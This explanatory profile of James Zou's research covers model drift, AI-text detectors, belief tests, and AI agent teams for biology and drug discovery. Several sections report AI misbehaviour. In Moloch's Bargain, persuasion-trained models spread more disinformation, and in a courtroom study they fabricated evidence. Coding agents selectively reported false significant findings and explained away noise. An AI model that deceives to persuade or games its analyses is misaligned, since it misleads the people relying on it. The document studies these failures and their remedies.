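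*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes drift in a newer model. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, though the model's name had not changed. The 2026 paper also notes that none of these drift studies, including Zou's, reports the smallest change it could have detected.

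### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools and publishers responded to ChatGPT with programs meant to tell AI text from human text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven of these programs on human-written essays. They used 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

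On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were mislabelled by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. To test this explanation, the team had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's choice of words, and the error rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the error rate on them rose to 56.7%. Rewording also helped AI text evade detection. Asking ChatGPT to make its own college application essays more literary cut the detection rate from as much as 100% to 13%.

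The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as native language. The rewriting experiment avoids these differences by changing the wording of the same essays, so it is stronger evidence than the main comparison. Most of the detectors used GPT-2, which was four years old by then.

Later detectors have done better. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) reported that their detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, had near-perfect accuracy and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The company Pangram also reported in 2024 that its detector had no such bias, though it was testing its own product. The GRE results show that the bias is avoidable, but those detectors were trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on, so a school can't assume that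 a detector it buys is also unbiased.

### AI text in papers and peer reviews

Weixin Liang, a lead author of the detector study, also worked with Zou on a way to measure AI writing without judging any single document. It relies on the fact that language models use some words much more often than people do. Suppose a certain word appears in 0.1% of sentences that people wrote before ChatGPT, and in 1.1% of sentences that a language model writes on the same subjects. If the word now appears in 0.3% of sentences in new papers, the simplest explanation is a mixture in which a fraction α of the sentences come from AI:

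0.3 = (1 − α) × 0.1 + α × 1.1, so α = 0.2, or 20%.

The actual method uses many words together. It calculates how probable each new sentence would be under human and under AI word frequencies, then finds the α that makes the whole collection most probable. It cannot identify which authors used AI, so it cannot lead to a false accusation. But it would mistake the writing of people who have picked up words common in chatbot output for AI text, and would miss text from newer models that use different words.

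*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1,121,912 papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. The estimate for computer science abstracts had reached 22.5% by September 2024, according to United Nations University's *The Silent Revolution*. For mathematics papers and the Nature journals, it was at most 9%, according to Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?* The team's earlier estimates, discussed in a Stanford HAI interview, were 17.5% and 6.3% respectively.

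These figures are shares of sentences, so an estimate of 22.5% could mean that AI rewrote about a fifth of every abstract, or all of some abstracts and none of others. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) gives a share of papers, for those published in December 2025, and a paper can show signs of AI help even if its authors wrote most of its sentences. AI use has probably risen a great deal since 2024, though by less than the jump from 22.5% to 90% suggests.

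In 2024, Liang, Zou and colleagues estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

Zou's group then tested whether AI could improve reviews written by people. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. The system, built from several language models, read each review and privately suggested changes to comments that were vague, unprofessional or based on a misunderstanding of the paper. Automated checks blocked unreliable suggestions, and reviewers could ignore the rest. More than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews were eligible for this feedback.

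Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews, and together they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions. Updated reviews grew by an average of 80 words, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with authors later. The randomisation fully supports only this last comparison, because the reviewers who chose to update may have been more conscientious anyway. Longer discussions and clearer comments help authors, but they are not evidence that the conference accepted better papers.

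### Belief, knowledge and fact

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), with Zou as senior author, presents KaBLE, a test built around questions such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. The test uses 1,000 statements, half of them false, in each of 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version covering 24 models in November 2025, under the title *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*.

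All 24 models had trouble acknowledging a user's false belief. OpenAI's GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones, and DeepSeek R1 confirmed over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones. The models did much better with other people's false beliefs. Newer models were right about a third person's false beliefs 95% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the user's own. A doctor or therapist needs to know what a patient believes before correcting it, and The Independent reported that the researchers called on companies to "urgently" improve their models before using them in such settings.

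However, the question is odd, and a model may take it as a request to check the fact. Nguyen and Salim tested this explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), using ten open-weight models (models anyone can download), some newer than those in the original study. They replaced "I believe" with 17 other phrases. On average, accuracy with "I believe" was 28 points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", while with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

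They then read the models' written reasoning. On false statements, the models answered correctly 25.1% of the time when they checked the fact and 75.8% when they did not. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7% across "believe" and three similar phrases, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%.

These models can mostly separate a belief from a fact, but often do not when the prompt leaves the task unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor drew this distinction between capability and behaviour in 2023, and it weakens the "cannot" in the published title. It is of limited help to users, since few people would think to add an instruction clarifying the task, and even with one the models got about a fifth of the false beliefs wrong. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models.

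### Moloch's Bargain

Batu El and Zou (2025) asked in *Moloch's Bargain* whether training a model to win customers, votes or attention makes it less honest. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), about competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

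A model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and each chose one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the majority's choice. The second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items and had GPT-4o check each message against the source material for problems. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

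| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the source article gave a bombing's death toll as at least 78, but the trained model's post gave it as 80. The trained models also became slightly more persuasive, winning between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. El and Zou checked one of these gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

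The abstract makes the effects sound larger than they are. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen, while Llama's rate fell. Qwen's 40% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen, whose vote share rose less.

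El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18% relative to their starting rates. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The most consistent effect is thus on populism. El and Zou count populism as a failure because it oversimplifies and divides, but a populist message need not be false. They acknowledge that real audiences, unlike simulated ones, can check claims elsewhere and punish a liar.

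Later work makes the basic worry more convincing. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to identify. When the juror started out sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps. This effect is far larger than the one El and Zou found, and the training rewarded persuasion more directly.

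Wei and colleagues partly remedied the problem by giving the models guidance on acceptable tactics and honest examples to learn from, and by subtracting points for tactics such as fabrication and threats. This cut the use of such tactics by 72% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one, and both still became more persuasive. Training the models to recognise fabrications made them nearly perfect at spotting invented evidence but hardly reduced how often they used it.

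The effect does not always appear. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no clear change in deception after 50 training steps. But *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of models that bargain with each other, found that the models that pursued their own gain harder also deceived more, even without being rewarded for deception itself.

### Public statements

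Zou's public comments on language models have mostly concerned monitoring. In July 2023, Zou told Fortune, for Paolo Confino's article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...*, that tuning a model to improve at some tasks can make it worse at others. Zou called the models black boxes because outsiders cannot see how their design or training data have changed, and wanted continuous monitoring of their performance. Zou made a similar case at an industry meeting before the February 2024 promotion. According to Fiddler AI's summary, *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, Zou warned that making a model safer can make it worse at following instructions.

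In 2023 Liang, Zou and their coauthors "strongly" cautioned against using AI-text detectors in education, particularly on the work of non-native speakers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou criticised the lack of openness about when and how OpenAI updated its models, and advised companies that depend on such models to test them regularly themselves. They released their questions and the models' answers so that others could run similar tests.

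In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou wrote that market competition could set off a "race to the bottom", because a company keeps the profit from a persuasive model while the public suffers most of the harm from its falsehoods. They called for stronger governance and for incentives that make companies bear the consequences. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data, but they knew of no comparable block on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

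## AI agents that do research, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 Zou has worked increasingly on AI agents, language models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Zou's lecture slides *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists* contrast AI as a tool, such as EchoNet, with AI as a teammate that works with people on open-ended problems. Zou's group has built a small team of agents for laboratory research and a very large one for drug development. It has also studied how agents can mislead the scientists who use them.

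### The Virtual Lab

In spring 2024 John Pak, who leads a protein science group at the Biohub in San Francisco, introduced himself to Zou at a meeting of Biohub investigators. Pak had heard Zou say at the previous meeting that he wished he could do more experimental work. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job...* describes the resulting project, the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that plans research for human scientists to test. Kyle Swanson, a doctoral student in Zou's group, led the study, which *Nature* published in July 2025.

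A human researcher gives a question to a principal investigator (PI) agent, named after the role of the scientist who runs a university laboratory. The PI agent works out what expertise the question needs and creates specialist agents to supply it. Every project also has a critic agent that looks for errors. In a team meeting, the PI agent puts questions to the group, each specialist answers, the critic objects, and the PI agent sums up and asks more questions. After several rounds, it writes a summary. Specialists also meet the PI agent one to one, according to Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems*.

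Zou told the Precision World Medicine Conference that because a meeting can take less than a minute, the agents typically hold five on the same topic in parallel. They then merge the five summaries in another meeting.

The test case was to design proteins that bind to recent variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The PI agent created specialist agents in immunology, computational biology and machine learning. To Zou's surprise, they chose nanobodies, which are small, simple antibody fragments, over the more usual antibodies, because software can model smaller molecules more reliably.

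The agents then combined existing programs into a design process. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the process began with four known nanobodies and changed their amino acids. ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, estimated whether each altered nanobody was likely to be stable. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how it would fit against the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would bind. A weighted score of the three results determined which candidates went on to the next round of changes.

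This produced 92 nanobodies, which Pak's laboratory made and tested. Bacteria produced more than 90% of them in soluble form, a sign that the changes had not ruined the proteins. Two gained useful new binding. One, a version of the nanobody Nb21 with four amino acids changed, bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original Wuhan strain. The other, a version of Ty1 also with four changes, bound to JN.1, which unmodified Ty1 did not, and bound better to the Wuhan strain.

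A success rate of about 2% (two of 92 proteins) can still be useful, because a laboratory can test 92 proteins fairly easily. The results are a long way from a medicine. Binding to a virus doesn't guarantee stopping it from infecting cells, and Kim and colleagues say they still need to test for that, as well as for safety and how the body handles the protein. Stanford University's announcement presented the work as a basis for a new vaccine, which is even further from what the experiments measured.

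### What the humans did

People wrote only about 1% of the words in the Virtual Lab's discussions, but they contributed more than this figure suggests. They chose the problem, supplied software that the agents requested, ruled out ideas too expensive to test, and did all the laboratory work. Kim and colleagues note that the quality of the output depends heavily on how people word the agendas, so a few words there can have a large effect. Pak also had to pick out the useful recommendations because the agents lacked information about the laboratory's equipment and interests, as he explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026).

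The clearest gain was speed. The agents did the core planning in one or two hours of discussion and finished the whole design process in a few days. The Stanford Daily compares this with weeks or months for a human researcher.

The value of having several agents is less certain. Zou told Biohub that the critic was "quite essential" and reduced hallucinations, false statements that language models present as fact. He said in McKinsey's *James Zou on integrating AI agents into biology R&D and drug discovery* that mixed teams often had deeper and more creative ideas than a single agent. Kim and colleagues report that groups of agents without specialist roles repeated themselves and often failed to settle on a plan. But Swanson found that even the specialists were "too agreeable with each other", a serious fault in a system that relies on debate to find mistakes.

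### Teaching agents

Zou's group has tried two ways of making agents better at their jobs. One is a "school", in which a language model writes a list of questions about each topic an agent needs for its work, such as the program ESM, searches a library of biomedical papers for answers and summarises what it finds. Further training on the summaries then adds the information to the agent, and a quiz tests whether it worked. A language model's original training can't include anything published after it ended, and the school partly fills that gap.

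Mert Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues published TextGrad in *Nature* in 2025. Developers normally train a neural network by measuring its error and working backwards through the network to calculate how each part should change. That calculation needs numbers, but agents pass one another text, so TextGrad passes written criticism backwards instead. One language model evaluates an answer, and the system turns its comments into suggested changes to whatever produced the answer, such as the prompt. In Zou's example, a prompt asks a model to think step by step, and TextGrad adds an instruction to verify each step.

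TextGrad can improve anything that a language model can criticise usefully. Zou and colleagues applied it to programming problems, difficult science questions, druglike molecules for 58 target proteins, and radiotherapy plans, where the aim is to raise the dose inside a tumour and lower it elsewhere. However, if the evaluating model misjudges an answer, TextGrad will adjust the system in the wrong direction.

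### The Virtual Biotech

The Virtual Biotech applies the Virtual Lab's design to a whole drug company. Harrison Zhang, an MD-PhD student at Stanford, led the work, and *Science* published it in September 2026. A chief scientific officer agent agrees the scope of a question with the user, then divides the work among specialist agents in divisions that cover finding drug targets (the molecules in the body that a drug acts on), safety, choosing the type of drug, and clinical development. A reviewer agent examines the methods and claims and asks for more analysis where the evidence is incomplete. The chief scientific officer agent then writes a report.

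In the largest test, described in *The Virtual Biotech*, Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) had more than 37,000 agents read the records of 55,984 clinical trials and standardize each trial's outcome. The agents linked each drug's target to biological data, including how specific the target's gene is to particular cell types. The analysis took less than a week, according to Chan (2026) in *AI-powered biotech could shave years off of drug discovery*. Zou predicted that each agent would cost less than a dollar.

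Drugs aimed at cell-type-specific genes were 40% more likely to progress from Phase I, the first safety tests in people, to Phase II, which looks for early signs of benefit. They were 48% more likely to reach the market and had 32% lower rates of adverse events. A plausible reason is that a drug should disturb fewer healthy tissues if only a few kinds of cell use the gene it blocks.

However, the agents studied drugs that companies had already chosen to test, and those with cell-type-specific targets may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose that 20% of drugs for blood diseases reach the market and 10% of all others do, whatever their targets. If 80% of the drugs with specific targets are for blood diseases, but only 20% of the rest are, the success rates will be 18% and 12%. Specific targets will then appear to raise the chance of success by half, although in this example they have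 no effect. Researchers can adjust for disease area, but not for differences that nobody recorded, such as how well a company understood the biology before it began. The result is a good reason to consider cell specificity when choosing a target, but it doesn't show that switching to a more specific target would raise a drug's chances by 48%.

Experts with doctorates checked several of the key findings and reproduced each one, which makes a simple error in those analyses unlikely. But the team selected which findings to check, so the check does not give an error rate for all of the system's work. Repeating an analysis also repeats any bias in the data.

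In a second test, the agents assessed B7-H3, a protein that many cancers produce in excess, as a target for treating lung cancer. They proposed an antibody–drug conjugate, an antibody that carries a toxic drug to cells with that protein. Zou told Chan that the agents devised this strategy in late 2024 and that a drug company independently arrived at it in August 2025. The Stanford Daily identifies the company as Merck.

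The strategy was not new in 2024. *Tumor-derived biomarkers predict efficacy of B7H3 antibody-drug conjugate treatment...* (Agarwal, Hurt and Kelly, 2023) had already studied such a drug in another cancer. BioCentury's *B7-H3 promise builds in underserved cancers* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the FDA was reviewing one from Daiichi and Merck, and that a second, from Hansoh and GSK, had succeeded in late-stage trials. Drugs at that stage have usually been in development for years. The case therefore confirms that the agents can reach a conclusion experts find sensible, but it is poor evidence that they can find a promising target before anyone else. Zou's team is not pursuing B7-H3, because companies are already developing drugs against it.

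The agents also examined why vixarelimab, a drug for ulcerative colitis, had disappointed in a trial. They suggested that when the drug blocks one inflammatory signal, related signals may take over, and proposed a broader biological marker for choosing patients. Only a new trial could test this. The project's website, The Virtual Biotech, describes the system's results as hypotheses that need further testing.

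### Agentic Bootstrap

Analysts can introduce bias by exploring data before choosing what to report, and AI agents make this problem worse because they can try thousands of analyses at little cost. Russo and Zou derived a limit on this bias in 2015. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) measured what happens when the analyst is an AI agent with an opinion.

They used four disputed questions: how immigration changes support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria influences body weight. For each question, they used a short paragraph based on positions from the literature to give 20 agents one belief and another 20 an opposing one. Every agent had the same data and instruction to be rigorous, and none was told to reach a particular result.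 Each tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

On all four questions, the agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs. For immigration, the agents could also be compared with 42 human research teams that had earlier analyzed the same survey. Estimated effects differed by 0.020 between pro- and anti-immigration agents, and by 0.028 between pro- and anti-immigration human teams. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained between the agents, which can only have come from their choices.

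The logs show that the two camps got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and diverged further when it picked a model to report. In one case, two agents found the same small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent took it as a consistent pattern, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and went on to adjust for them.

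Peer review would not easily have caught this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, three experts per report, and a majority passed 31 of them. But the experts often disagreed, so a pass means only that the analysis was defensible.

Miao and colleagues propose judging a result against all the defensible analyses that someone might have reported. Their method, Agentic Bootstrap, has agents with opposing and neutral beliefs run many analyses, records every one, and keeps those that pass review. A reported result t₀ then gets an m-value:

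m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)},

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection. If 1% of the analyses give a result as low as the reported one or lower, m is 0.02. A p-value concerns a different uncertainty. It keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance in the data would produce so extreme a result if there were no effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis.

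For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed review, and 71% of them gave a negative effect. The range containing the middle 95% of the estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval. The choice of analysis thus mattered more than chance in the survey sample, though a published study normally reports only the uncertainty from sampling. The collection of analyses cost about $100.

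Of the human teams' results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been typical of the collection. Among statistically significant results, the figure was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The 40% is fairly compared with the agents' 16.7% because significant results are naturally more extreme than others.

Miao and colleagues regard this excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that appear nowhere in the agents' collection, and such methods could give extreme results without any selection. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that the agents' analyses varied along seven predetermined kinds of choice. In another study, which gave agents looser instructions, about a third of the 1,120 recorded choices fell outside a fixed list. Repeating the work with a different company's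 agent gave very similar m-values, but both agents could have missed the same methods.

A low m-value means that a result is unusual, not that it is wrong. If only one team noticed a flaw in everyone else's approach, its result would be unusual too. The m-value is best used to decide which findings need a closer look.

### Views on AI-led research

In October 2025 Zou and colleagues held Agents4Science, a conference at which AI systems were the lead authors and the reviewers. In *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (Armitage, 2026), Zou says an agent counts as a project's lead researcher when it has the idea, analyzes the data and writes the paper mostly by itself, with some human supervision. Zou's lab uses agents at almost every stage of research. Its Paper2Agent project turns a published paper into an agent that can answer questions about it.

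Zou told Biohub that AI can now be "a primary driver of the whole process" of discovery. He expects each human researcher to become a "mini-PI" who delegates work to agents and reviews the critical steps. He thinks changing people's habits will take longer than preparing the technology. But he says the agents currently show "combinatorial creativity", meaning they combine existing tools well and are worse at inventing new ones. The Virtual Lab's nanobody designs are an example, since they came from three existing programs.

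Zou also says that agents should complement human researchers. Agents still make mistakes, so experts need to check their findings and laboratories need to test them. On safety, Zou pointed Chan to safeguards such as the Virtual Biotech's reviewer agent.

Other scientists doubt that checks of this kind are enough. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A sound test would report a significant effect about 5% of the time, but the agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but the correction failed because they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski found that Claude, when given pure noise, supplied a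 neat explanation for each false finding. Fa and Culjak (2026) warn in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents speed up the production of plausible claims based on selected analyses.

This problem is harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, because an expert who reruns the agent's code on the same data will get the same significant result. The kind of check that Zou's team used for the Virtual Biotech would therefore miss it. New data or the laboratory tests that Zou recommends would expose it, but many questions in social science and medicine can't be tested with a quick experiment.

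Gunsilius and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which works because a researcher can reset an agent, unlike a person, and run it again. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and calculate λ, the ratio of how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable to how often it chooses that analysis overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the original. If an agent reports p = 0.03 but is twice as likely to choose that analysis when the result looks favourable as it is overall, the corrected value is 0.06, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. In simulations, the correction reduced false findings to about 5%.

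Agentic Bootstrap complements Zou's rerunning method. It can assess a result that a human team published years ago, which the rerunning method can't do because the team can't repeat the work as if for the first time. The rerunning method gives a p-value with its usual meaning, but only if the agent behaves consistently and the researcher did not adjust the instructions after seeing results. Gunsilius and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Queen and Zou on how quickly findings about particular AI models go out of date, a problem that applies to the error rates in both studies.

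### Company roles

Bloomberg Law reported on April 24, 2026, that Zou was raising money for Human Intelligence, a company that would build AI models to improve research on the human body (*Stanford Professor Targets $1 Billion Valuation for AI Startup*). The report relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the company wanted about $100 million. Zou did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

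The Next Web's *The Stanford professor behind an FDA-cleared cardiac AI wants $1 billion...* treats the company as a likely vehicle for Zou's work on teams of agents. Bloomberg instead connects it to a physiology model that his lab published earlier in 2026. That model is probably SleepFM, which was trained on about 585,000 hours of overnight sleep recordings from about 65,000 people, including brain activity, heartbeat and breathing. SleepFM predicted 130 conditions from a single night's recording with a concordance index of at least 0.75. This means that in at least 75% of comparable pairs of people, it gave the higher risk to the person who developed the condition sooner, compared with 50% for guessing.

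Zou also sits on Amgen's scientific advisory board. According to The Next Web, his lab has produced or advised more than ten companies, including Gradio.
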